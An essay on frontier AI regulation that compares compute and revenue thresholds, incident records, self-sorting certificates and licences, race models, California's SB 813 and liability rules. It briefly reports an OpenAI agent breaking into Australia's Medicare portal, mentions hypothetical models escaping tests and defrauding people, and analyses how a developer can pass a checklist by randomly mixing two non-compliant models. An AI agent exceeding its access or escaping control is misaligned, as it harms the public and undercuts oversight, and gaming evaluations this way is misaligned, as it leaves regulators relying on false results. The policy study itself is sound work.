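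Some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security systems. It might also combine models that are not especially worrying alone but could be together. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a company has a very capable autonomous agent without dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model with that knowledge. A law that covers the company can address all these dangers. It also need not define when a modified model becomes a new one, because the company could report regularly on any major new capabilities it had found in its systems.

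These are good reasons to regulate companies as a whole, but weaker reasons to think that large companies are the careless ones. Size mostly indicates how much harm a company could do. That can still be useful in Shavell's model, where the right level of care rises with potential harm. With the accident probabilities used earlier, if an accident did harm of 64 at each large company and 16 at each small one, the right standards would be 6 and 2, and a regulator could set both by looking only at size. But if harm depends on carelessness, and carelessness is unrelated to size, then size doesn't help the regulator. If an accident did harm of 9 at eight companies and 144 at two, the regulator would expect an average harm of 36 in both size groups and set a standard of 4 for each, the same standard it would have set without dividing them.

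Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is arguably to help governments and the public understand the risks. For that purpose, it makes sense to start with the companies that build the most powerful systems, careful or not. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that their threshold would identify careless companies.

### A record of incidents

A company's record is the only one of these signs that directly reflects its conduct. Australia recently had a chance to base rules on one. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the incident completely unacceptable. In November ministers responded by proposing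 safety duties for "all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia", not just OpenAI, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

A single incident is weaker evidence that a company is careless than it seems. Suppose two of ten developers are careless, and that each year a careless developer has a 20% chance of a serious incident and a careful one has a 5% chance. The two careless developers would average 0.4 incidents a year between them, and so would the eight careful ones. An incident would therefore raise the chance that a company is careless from 20% to 50%, while a year without one would lower it only to about 17%. A regulator that applied its rules only to companies with incidents would usually miss a careless developer in the first year, and on average half the companies it regulated would be careful.

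The incident record is even less informative when companies conceal incidents. If careless companies hid half of their incidents and careful companies reported all of theirs, there would be only a one-in-three chance that a reported incident came from a careless company. Stricter rules for companies that report incidents would also give every company a reason to report fewer. Australia's parliamentary committee on AI has suggested limiting how the government can use voluntarily disclosed information against the company that disclosed it, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). That would encourage reporting, but it would also limit how regulators could use the record to decide which companies should face stricter rules.

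Regulators can use records more easily to decide penalties than to decide whom to regulate. A government review of the Medicare incident suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. The offence would apply to every developer but punish only careless ones, provided a court could tell afterwards what steps were reasonable. Until a careless developer's model did harm, the offence could only deter it. This is a serious gap for the worst harms, because identifying careless developers this way would mean waiting for a catastrophe.

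### Whom current and proposed laws bind

Lawmakers have mostly used compute and company size to decide which developers to regulate. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that American frontier AI bills often combine a high compute threshold with a test of computing cost or revenue. It also finds that the European Union sets lower thresholds and can designate smaller models directly if they pose a systemic risk. Two proposals give more detailed tests. One is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Franklin co-sponsors. The other is a policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June and then developed into a draft federal bill.

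| Law or plan | Which developers it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Signed September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of models above a high compute threshold, with a further test of cost or revenue | Signed December 2025 |
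| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California and New York | Approved by June 2026 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | All providers, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or designated individually) | Enacted 2024 |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties in two higher tiers based on revenue and AI spending | Introduced July 2026, under revision in November |
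| Anthropic's draft bill (scope from its June framework) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations that have over $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Private draft shared with Congress |
| Australia's plan | All "frontier AI" companies operating in the country, with no threshold yet | Announced November 2026 |

None of these tests measures how careful a developer is. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies that an earlier draft of the federal bill would have covered. That draft set a single threshold of $500 million in annual revenue for developers that had trained a frontier model. It would have excluded thousands of smaller companies, but it made no distinction among these five. Franklin remarked that not every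 developer should be regulated the same way, but his bill would differentiate only by size, giving large developers heavier duties than small ones.

The FRONTIER Act goes furthest in varying what it requires. A "large" developer would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit each year. A "very large" developer would also face assessments by government-licensed verification organisations. Large developers are those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. For very large developers, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. The bill uses computing power, revenue and spending as proxies for capability, although Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes the obligations as depending on what a system can do. Two developers of the same size would have the same duties even if one had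 a far better safety record.

The California Legislature found that the major companies had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers were reporting consistently enough to protect the public. It made reporting mandatory for every frontier developer, with fuller duties for the large ones, instead of trying to pick out the poor reporters. That choice reflects the usual argument for a uniform rule.

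Anthropic's call for equal treatment leaves some room to consider a developer's conduct through its evaluation record. Under its framework, no developer could gain or lose for reasons unrelated to its models' capabilities or evaluation record. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft bill would let the government seek to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Every covered developer would have to submit to evaluation, but only those whose models turned out to be dangerous would face the harshest measures. Enforcement would be targeted, but officials would depend on the uniform evaluation rule for the information they need to target it.

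Politico reported in November that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, was rewriting the bill and might proceed without its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, and would override only state laws that are less strict. The reported changes do not include a test of how careful a developer is.

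### Companies that thresholds miss

A laboratory could raise several billion dollars from investors, train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and use it only for its own research, selling nothing. Under SB 53 it would be a frontier developer, so it would have to report critical safety incidents and could not retaliate against whistleblowers. But without $500 million in revenue it would not be a large frontier developer, so it would not have to publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. The FRONTIER Act would leave it out of both higher tiers however much it spent, because a company has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test. Anthropic's framework would cover it because passing either test is enough, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would cover it too.

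A laboratory that uses its models only in-house is a poor candidate for lighter treatment, since those are the models officials know least about. Its low revenue may reasonably suggest that it can't afford an audit, but is a bad guide to whether it needs one. A test that counts research spending avoids giving such a laboratory lighter treatment because of its low revenue, at almost no extra cost to small companies.

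Thresholds also miss dangerous models that are cheap to make. The California Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future, and that further legislation might then be necessary. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly concede that entity-based regulation of a few large developers would not be enough if many companies could build models capable of helping someone make a biological weapon. They admit they have no very good answer, and recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

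Fixed computing thresholds become outdated. As computing gets cheaper, more companies cross the threshold and the law starts to cover models that are no longer near the frontier, so a regulator might have to raise it. But better training methods let developers reach a dangerous level of capability with less computing, so a regulator might also have to lower the threshold to cover models the law would otherwise miss.

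The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to set thresholds that include the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, and to review those thresholds at least every two years. But the department could only raise them. If officials found that models trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations had become dangerous, they would have to ask Congress for a new law. This protects companies against a regulator that keeps expanding its reach, but it makes a threshold that leaves out risky developers much harder to correct.

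California can raise or lower its thresholds, but slowly. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains that the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can adopt the changes. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general make them by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, and that lawmakers consider a capability threshold as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

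Thresholds based on a developer's size probably need fewer updates than thresholds based on its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the group of companies at the frontier changes much more slowly than the models do, and that officials without technical training can follow those changes more easily. This is the best argument for a size threshold, even though size is a weak indicator of how careful a developer is.

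### Staying below the line

A threshold can also change how companies near it behave. The clearest evidence comes from France, where labour law places many extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees, such as setting up a works council. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found that unusually many had just under 50 employees, with a sharp drop in the number of firms after that point.

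Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen explain the pattern with a model in which better-managed firms grow larger. A firm that would otherwise have 52 employees gives up little by stopping at 49, so it stays small and avoids the duties. A firm that would have 200 would give up too much, so it grows and pays. The size of the bulge at 49 shows how expensive firms think the duties are. Garicano and his colleagues estimate that the rules cost affected firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at about 3.4% of GDP given how rigid French wages were, or about 1.3% if wages could have fallen freely.

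AI developers have similar incentives. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies might exploit uncertainty about what counts toward a compute threshold to keep their models just below it, and that regulators might respond with intrusive training-run audits that make nobody safer. They do not cite a developer that has done this. Bunching would also be very hard to detect among five or ten companies, whereas the French study covered a whole population of firms.

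A company could try to avoid a size threshold by dividing its spending among legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would rarely work, because courts and regulators have long experience treating connected companies as one, and because the attempt would be obvious with so few companies near the frontier. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both combine the revenue of affiliated companies.

The French results suggest that the developers most likely to avoid a compute threshold are those whose models are well behind the best. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a company planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ could stay under it by cutting the run by about a tenth, while a company planning 10²⁷ would have to cut nine-tenths and give up any chance of competing at the frontier. Such avoidance is tolerable as long as the models below the threshold are fairly harmless, but it would matter a great deal if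 one of them could help someone build a weapon.

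## Rules that lead developers to sort themselves

A regulator may not have to identify careful developers itself if it can offer terms that only they would accept. Car insurers do something similar when they offer a cheaper policy that makes the driver pay the first part of any claim. Drivers who expect few accidents tend to choose it, so the insurer learns something about their risk without monitoring their driving.

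Suppose a regulator offers each of the ten developers a safety certificate worth $20 million, perhaps because holders can compete for government contracts. To earn it, a developer has to keep full records of its testing and let an inspector read them. The eight careful companies already keep such records, so the certificate costs each of them only $5 million. The two careless ones would each have to spend $30 million rebuilding their testing from scratch. Only the careful companies apply, so the regulator can now tell the two groups apart.

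The regulator needs to know roughly what the certificate would cost each kind of company. If the certificate were worth only $3 million, nobody would apply. If it were worth $40 million, all ten would, which is good only if the careless companies rebuild their testing rather than fake the records. Finding the careless companies does not make them careful. The regulator could inspect them first, but companies that foresaw this would have another reason to fake their records.

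### Optional pledges in a race

Even a careful company may refuse good terms if accepting them means losing to a faster rival. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between two companies to dominate a field with AI. Each company either takes safety precautions or ignores them. Precautions cost c per round and limit a company's speed to 1. A company that ignores them avoids this cost and moves at a speed s greater than 1, so it finishes in W/s rounds instead of W. The first to finish wins a prize B, and companies that finish together share it. A company that never takes precautions has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

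Han and colleagues simulate 100 companies. Each tends to copy whichever strategy is earning more and occasionally tries another at random, rather than calculating its best strategy.

In a short race the prize is so large that c hardly matters, and speed decides almost everything. Two safe companies each expect B/2 over W rounds. Two unsafe companies each expect (1 − p)sB/2 over the same time, because they reach the prize s times as fast but may lose it. The two companies are therefore better off if both are safe only when

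p > 1 − 1/s.

Safe behaviour spreads under a stricter condition, because it has to earn more on average against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe company gets B/2 against a safe rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe company gets (1 − p)sB against a safe rival and (1 − p)sB/2 against an unsafe one. Safe behaviour comes out ahead only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

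If ignoring precautions makes a company 50% faster, so that s is 1.5, these boundaries fall at 33% and 78%.

| Risk of disaster (s = 1.5) | Better for the two companies together | What companies end up doing | Name of the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Innovation |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Dilemma |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Compliance |

At a risk of 50%, for example, each of two safe companies expects half the prize. If one drops its precautions, it expects three-quarters of the prize and its rival almost nothing. If both drop them, each expects only three-eighths. Each company does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had stayed safe. More competitors make this worse, as the dilemma zone reaches up to 94% with five teams and, by the same formula, would reach about 98% with ten.

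In this model, a rule against unsafe behaviour helps only in the dilemma zone. It is unnecessary at higher levels of risk, where companies are already safe, and harmful at lower ones. At a risk of 10%, for example, two unsafe companies each expect 1.35 times what two safe ones would, so making both safe would reduce their expected gains by about a quarter.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, found this kind of over-regulation when they added punishment to the model. In their version, a safe company can slow down an unsafe rival by giving up some of its own speed, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. Strong punishment can make safe behaviour win throughout the dilemma zone, but it can also suppress risk-taking where the companies would gain from it. Rewards for safe companies,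 such as sharing staff or knowledge with them, avoided that problem in several of the cases they studied.

A regulator could limit punishment to unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, but it would have to know p and s before the technology had shown how dangerous it was. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes optional pledges to get around this. Before a race, each company can offer to pledge to be safe, and the pledge takes effect only if both agree. If a company then breaks it, its rival or an outside institution such as the European Union slows it down. A company that refuses to pledge can be unsafe without penalty.

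Each company in the game can pledge and keep its word, pledge and cheat, or openly refuse to pledge and take the risk. Some of those that keep their word also punish a partner who cheats. Most importantly, companies willing to pledge also take the risk when the other company refuses. A refuser therefore cannot overtake a company that is holding back, and it gains nothing from refusing unless both companies are better off taking the risk.

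In the simulations, players who openly refuse to pledge take over when the risk is low. Players who pledge, keep their word and punish cheats take over in the lower part of the dilemma zone. When the risk is high, companies are safe even without pledging. Han and colleagues found much the same when an institution did the punishing. Some cheats survived if punishing did the punisher a lot of harm and the offender only a little more. With an outside institution, weaker penalties also worked less well in the dilemma zone.

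The regulator does not need anyone to estimate the risk under this scheme, because companies reveal what they think of it by pledging or refusing. But pledges in the model distinguish between races rather than between companies, since both companies in a race face the same p and the same s. A company that refuses thinks the gamble is worth taking, which does not make it more careless than its rival. A pledge might separate developers if some had worse containment than others, but the simulations do not test this.

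The threat that makes pledging work could also increase the danger. If one of the ten developers refused to pledge and the careful eight responded by dropping their own precautions, there would be nine dangerous companies instead of one. Han and colleagues leave pledges among more than two companies to later work. If such a pledge needed everyone's agreement, as a pledge between two companies does, either careless company could block it.

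### When a disaster harms outsiders

A disaster in the basic model harms only the company that took the risk. In a variant, Han and colleagues let it also destroy some or all of a safe rival's gains. This makes little difference in a short race, because a safe company that is losing to an unsafe one has few gains to lose. Neither version includes harm to anyone outside the race. In their paper on incentives, Han and colleagues say that the risk is directed more towards individual developers or users than towards everyone. That is hard to accept for frontier models. For example, when an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the victim was a public health insurance scheme outside the race.

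The assumption matters most in long races, where income along the way counts for more than the prize. In Han and colleagues' main example, precautions halve a company's income, so if nobody detects unsafe behaviour, companies are better off skipping precautions as long as the risk of disaster is below 50%. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking in such races, though few people who might be hurt in the disaster would agree.

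Harm to outsiders is easy to add to the short race. Suppose a disaster costs outsiders k times as much as it costs the company. For every 1 that two safe companies would gain, two unsafe companies produce s(1 − p) for themselves and a loss of spk for everyone else. Safe behaviour is then better for society whenever

p > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + k).

If s is 1.5 and outsiders lose nine times as much as the company, the lower boundary falls from 33% to 3.3%. If they lose 99 times as much, it falls to 0.33%. The upper boundary stays at 78%, because companies do not bear the extra harm and so behave as before. Most of the innovation zone therefore becomes part of the dilemma zone.

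This change weakens the case for optional pledges much more than the case for punishment, because pledges can solve a problem that developers have with one another but not one that they jointly impose on other people. Two companies both gain from a pledge only if both would be better off safe, which still requires a risk above 33%. Between 3.3% and 33%, they would decline to pledge, honestly and without penalty, although society would want them to be safe. A rule that punished all unsafe behaviour would be right in that range and would over-regulate only below 3.3%.

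### Licences that only compliant developers want

A licence can make carelessness unprofitable for each company, whatever companies would prefer as a group. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, study a regulator that can see how a model behaves in tests but not how the company built it. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, and its test results determine how much it may earn. The regulator wants every provider that meets the requirement to expect a profit under at least one licence, and every provider that breaks it to expect to earn less than its fee under all of them. Singh and colleagues call this a "perfect market outcome", because every compliant provider enters the market and every non-compliant one chooses to stay out.

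As an invented example, suppose a model must refuse more than 95% of dangerous requests. The provider pays a $19 million fee to apply, and the regulator tests the model on one randomly chosen dangerous request. If the model refuses, the provider is allowed to earn $20 million. If it complies, the provider earns nothing. A company whose model refuses 99% of such requests expects to earn $19.8 million, which is more than the fee, so it applies. A company whose model refuses 90% expects to earn only $18 million, so it does not. The rule separates the two companies because each already knows its model's refusal rate, even though the result of one request would be very weak evidence of that rate.

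The regulator could also use an ordinary pass-or-fail test. If the fee is C and a provider that passes can earn up to R, then to deter non-compliant providers, their chance of passing by luck must be at most C/R. In one of the experiments by Singh and colleagues, the fee is 15 and the cap is 250, so the limit is 6%. The test must be very accurate when a licence is valuable. If the right to sell a frontier model were worth $10 billion and the fee were $10 million, the test would have to stop at least 99.9% of careless developers to deter them from applying. A regulator with a less accurate test would have to charge far more.

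#### Why checklists fail

Singh and colleagues prove that licences can achieve the perfect outcome if and only if any random mixture of non-compliant behaviours also counts as non-compliant. (Formally, the set of non-compliant behaviours must be closed and convex, known as a credal set.) Suppose a company has two non-compliant models and sends each request to one of them at random. Its expected earnings under any licence are the average of what the two models would earn, so if neither model can recover the fee, the mixture can't either. If the law counts the mixture as compliant, the regulator must therefore either shut out a compliant provider or offer a licence that is also profitable for one of the non-compliant models.

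A single threshold on an average, such as the 95% refusal rate, meets the condition because a mixture of two models below 95% is also below 95%. A checklist usually does not meet it. One example of a checklist is a law that requires a refusal rate above 95% for cyberattacks and, separately, for biological weapons.

| | Cyberattack requests refused | Biological weapon requests refused | Meets both requirements |
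|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 92% | No |
| Model B | 92% | 100% | No |
| Each request sent to A or B at random | 96% | 96% | Yes |

The company now passes without having improved either model. Singh and colleagues simulated a similar trick, in which a provider drew its behaviour at random from three prohibited patterns. The provider got a profitable licence when the regulator compared its results with each prohibited pattern separately, but not when the regulator also prohibited every mixture of the three.

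Prohibiting every mixture keeps out careless companies, but also some careful ones. In the example, the regulator would have to require that the two refusal rates average more than 97.5%. A company whose model refuses 97% of both kinds of request would then be unable to get a profitable licence, even though it meets both of the original requirements. The regulator could instead replace the checklist with a weighted average, but then a model's strength on cyberattacks could make up for its weakness on biological weapons. Neither workaround is very attractive when each item on the checklist represents a different catastrophe.

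Singh and colleagues also tried licences on real image-recognition models that classified birds as landbirds or waterbirds. One model relied on the background, so it tended to misclassify waterbirds on land, and it never recovered its fee. Another, which they had trained to rely less on the background, reached the maximum payout. This shows that the mechanism can work with actual test data, but recognising birds is much simpler than anything a frontier regulator would test for.

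Developers would also have to know how their own models behave, and a company that wrongly believed its model was safe would apply for a licence in good faith. Dangerous behaviour is hard to measure accurately. A licence to sell would not restrict a laboratory that uses its models only for its own research.

### Private certification and California's SB 813

Governments short of technical staff could leave much of this testing to private organisations. Singh and colleagues mention proposals by Hadfield and Clark and by Bova and colleagues for "regulatory markets", in which developers would have to buy compliance services. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary version, in which private bodies that the government authorises and oversees would certify developers that opted in. In return for meeting a stated standard,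 certified developers would get a "safe harbour" that protects them from lawsuits over harm customers cause by misusing the models.

Ball wants several certifiers to compete, each setting its own standards and auditing its clients about once a year. A developer would lose its protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would cover only misuse by customers, so it would not apply if one of the developer's own models escaped from a test and defrauded people.

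A safe harbour sorts developers less well than the $20 million certificate, because it is worth most to the companies likeliest to face lawsuits. Suppose a careful developer expects to pay $10 million in misuse claims and a careless one $60 million. Certification costs the careful developer $5 million, while an honest certifier makes the careless one spend $50 million on better safeguards. Both gain by joining, and the careless developer becomes safer. But if a lax certifier would approve the careless developer for $8 million without any changes, it gains $52 million and has a stronger incentive to join than the careful developer, which gains only $5 million.

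The scheme therefore depends on certifiers being strict, but competition for clients might push them to be lenient. Ball answers that the government could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would strip all its clients of their protection. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. This might work well with many developers, but with only ten, a certifier could depend on two or three of them for most of its income, and the government might hesitate to expose all of that certifier's clients to lawsuits at once.

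California considered a similar exchange but enacted very little of it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's source as Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a 2025 draft would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This protection was weaker than Ball's safe harbour, since victims could still win, but it also covered harms that did not involve misuse. The certifiers' plans had to address cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, manipulation, and models that act autonomously or escape. If developers had to meet a separate standard for each, the result would be the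 sort of checklist that Singh and colleagues warn about.

Later drafts dropped the presumption. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a version with two sets of standards, a minimum set for legal compliance and an advanced set for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum. The advanced standards could have let careful developers distinguish themselves, but the legislature left them out too.

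Newsom signed the final law on September 9, 2026. It requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers do not have to hire an auditor, but those that do may pay market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a recognised audit of that system is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

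A companion law, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state from 2029. Auditors cannot review their own earlier work, and their reports must list deficiencies and remedies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). The law's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But neither law requires an audit, so developers can still assess themselves. BSA, a software industry group, called the framework for verifiers premature because California had not yet decided which uses of AI needed an independent audit.

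The reward for a voluntary audit is now small and uncertain. Mondaq suggests that a court might treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but notes that the law's wording is unclear. A careless developer has good reason to avoid an audit, since the report would list its failings and a victim's lawyers might obtain it. A careful developer has less to fear but may not think the benefit is worth the cost. If most careful developers also skip audits, the regulator can infer almost nothing about a developer's carefulness from the lack of one.

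Investors might make the reward larger. Mondaq advises them to check whether a company has had an audit and to ask questions if it has not. If enough investors did this, the most careful developers would get audits first. Investors would then think worse of the rest, giving the next most careful a reason to follow, until only companies with something to hide had no audit. This process needs investors who care about safety failings, and a fast-growing developer may find plenty who do not.

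Newsom has considered stronger measures. On September 18 he ordered the agency to publish its criteria for verifiers by May 2027, ahead of the original January 2028 deadline. He also asked for recommendations by November 16, 2026 on placing verifiers inside frontier companies to check their safety frameworks. If California required this of every frontier company, private inspectors would enforce a uniform rule, and developers would no longer sort themselves.

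### Liability after harm

Legal liability is the oldest way to make companies sort themselves. Each company decides how much care to take based on what it might have to pay in damages. In a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell named four conditions that determine whether liability works better than rules set in advance.

Liability works better when companies know more than the regulator about their own risks and precautions. It also tends to cost less to run, because courts act only after something goes wrong, while inspectors must be paid every year. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for all the harm they might do, or when they are likely to escape a lawsuit, perhaps because victims can't tell who harmed them or because each lost too little to justify suing.

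For frontier AI, these conditions do not all favor the same approach. Developers clearly know more than officials about their own conduct, though neither side may know how dangerous the next model is. The saving in running costs is probably small compared with what is at stake, because there are few companies to inspect. Lawsuits may be hard to win when a criminal has used a model to plan an attack and it is unclear how much the model helped. The disasters that worry regulators most could cost more than any developer owns.

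The earlier example illustrates the effect of being unable to pay. The probability of an accident is 1/(2 + x), and the harm, now in billions of dollars, is 9 at each careful company and 144 at each careless one. Companies that always have to pay in full choose the right level of care, which is 1 for the careful companies and 10 for the careless ones, and the regulator doesn't have to know which companies are careful. Care and expected harm then add up to 76 across the ten companies, the lowest possible total.

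Now suppose that each careless company owns only $16 billion. (To keep things simple, spending on care does not reduce this sum.) After an accident it would pay $16 billion and go bankrupt, leaving victims with $128 billion of losses. It therefore chooses the x that minimises

x + 16/(2 + x),

which is 2. The probability of an accident is 1 in 4, compared with 1 in 12 if the company had taken the right amount of care. From the company's own point of view this is sensible, because its expected payment is only $4 billion. Victims can expect to lose another $32 billion that nobody will repay. Lawsuits deter the company only as far as its assets reach, which is the same gap that the race model leaves by letting a disaster cost a company everything it has gained and nothing more.

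The table compares this with other cases, including the best uniform standard, which requires a care level of 4 from everyone.

| Arrangement | Care at each careful company | Care at each careless company | Total cost for the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability, and every company can pay in full | 1 | 10 | 76 |
| Liability, but careless companies can pay only 36 | 1 | 4 | 88 |
| Uniform standard of 4 | 4 | 4 | 100 |
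| Liability, but careless companies can pay only 16 | 1 | 2 | 108 |
| Liability, every company can pay, but victims win damages only one time in ten | 0 | 1.8 | 115 |

Liability beats the uniform standard as long as the careless companies can pay at least about 21, roughly 15% of the harm, because it spares the careful companies a lot of unnecessary care. This result assumes that victims always sue and win. If they succeed only one time in ten, even companies that could pay in full take too little care, and the careful ones take none. A careless company would also take no care if the harm were so large that it could pay for only 1% of it.

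Liability therefore works well for frauds, leaks and other harms that a large developer could pay for, but poorly for catastrophes. This is a problem for Ball's proposal, which would lift liability for customer misuse but keep it for models that escape a company's control. An escaped model might do far more harm than its developer could pay for. One possible change would end the safe harbour for misuse above some amount of damage, such as $500 million. Victims could then sue over the largest misuse disasters, though they would still collect only what the company had.

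Governments can partly close the gap by requiring every developer to insure itself against harm it could not pay for. If an insurer could see how much care a company took, a careless company would face a fair premium of 48 at a care level of 1 and 12 at a care level of 10, so the extra care would be worth its cost. The insurer would need to know nearly everything that the regulator doesn't, but it could refuse to cover a company that kept inspectors out. It would probably also refuse to cover the largest losses.

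Companies that cannot pay damages are often small or new, and current laws, which use size thresholds, impose the lightest requirements on them. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue may have spent most of its investors' money on training by the time its model does harm. It would then have little left to lose in court, despite having been subject to the lightest requirements.

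## Whether a uniform rule is fair to careful developers

A rule can do more good than harm overall and still be unfair to some of those it binds. A careful developer can complain that it would keep risk acceptably low without the rule, that complying takes time and money, and that it bears this burden only because of what some other company might do. Evidence that the rule reduces risk does not answer this complaint. Husak (1995), in *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses*, makes a similar distinction about criminal law, between the frequent objection that a law is ineffective or counterproductive and objections of principle, which appeal to somebody's rights. He notes that few theorists would want to legalise domestic violence if they learned that criminal penalties did little to prevent it.

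People make the same complaint about alcohol. Cato Unbound's *A License to Drink?* (2008) opposes special taxes on drink because they "punish the majority for the sins of a minority". The essay does not object in principle to ordering convicted drunk drivers to stop drinking for a time, since they have at least endangered others. But if enforcing such orders meant giving every drinker a licence that a court could revoke, a measure aimed at a dangerous few would again burden drinkers in general.

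"Punish" is too strong a word for most safety rules. A passenger who walks through an airport scanner has not been accused of anything, because everyone else walks through it too. But an inspector who visited only one of the ten developers would imply suspicion of that company. Under a uniform rule, a careful developer can object to the cost of complying but not to being blamed, so the size of that cost matters a great deal.

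### Acting on what is true of a class

Feinberg's *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, which begins with *Harm to Others* (1984), gives the best-known liberal account of what the state may forbid. As Husak summarises it, the only good reason to punish people is to prevent them from wrongfully harming others. An act harms someone in this sense only if it both sets back their interests and wrongs them. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop suffers a setback, but nobody has wronged him.

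This account applies easily to theft, because every theft violates someone's rights. Husak writes about what he calls nonconsummate offences, which forbid conduct that causes harm on some occasions but not others. He argues that philosophers' progress on crimes like theft is of little help with these offences. If the law banned releasing a frontier model without an outside test, doing so would be such an offence, since many untested models would harm nobody.

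Feinberg weighs the size and probability of the possible harm from risky conduct against the conduct's value. The graver the harm, the less likely it has to be before the state may step in. Applying this test to a whole class of developers raises the question of whose probability counts. Suppose each careless developer has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and each careful one has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If two in ten are careless, officials would put the chance for a developer they know nothing about at roughly 1 in 480. A uniform rule based on that estimate would treat a careful company as about twenty times more dangerous than it is.

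If the disaster could kill thousands of people, a 1 in 480 chance of it seems ample reason to require a test. It is a much weaker reason to forbid training, because a ban would also destroy the value of what the eight careful companies do. Feinberg's reasoning therefore supports light restrictions on the whole class more strongly than heavy ones. The careful company might also be wrong that its own risk is 1 in 10,000, although lawmakers who have never seen inside the company can hardly judge that better.

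Feinberg's limits apply to criminal punishment, and a legislature presumably needs less justification for a fee or a civil fine. If skipping a test were punishable by prison, a court could convict someone whose model was harmless. Husak says most theorists would allow punishment only for wrongful and blameworthy conduct. Whether skipping the test is wrong depends partly on whether careful developers have a duty to comply.

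Schauer, cited earlier on over-inclusive rules, defended acting on such averages in a later book, *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). According to *Generalizing Disability*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, he argues that classifying people is morally defensible, unavoidable and sometimes desirable. Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004) describes two disputes over such classifications. Some European football stadiums considered refusing entry to all English spectators because of a violent minority. Dog owners protested against laws banning pit bulls, although the Humane Society found that pit bulls accounted for 20 of 28 recorded dog-bite deaths between 1983 and 1987 while making up 1% of American dogs.

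On these figures a pit bull was about 250 times as likely as another dog to kill someone, so the generalisation about the breed was well founded. But if the country had 50 million dogs, only about one pit bull in 125,000 killed anyone in a given year. Requiring owners to muzzle pit bulls in public would have been a small burden on the harmless ones, whereas destroying the whole breed would have been hard to defend to their owners.

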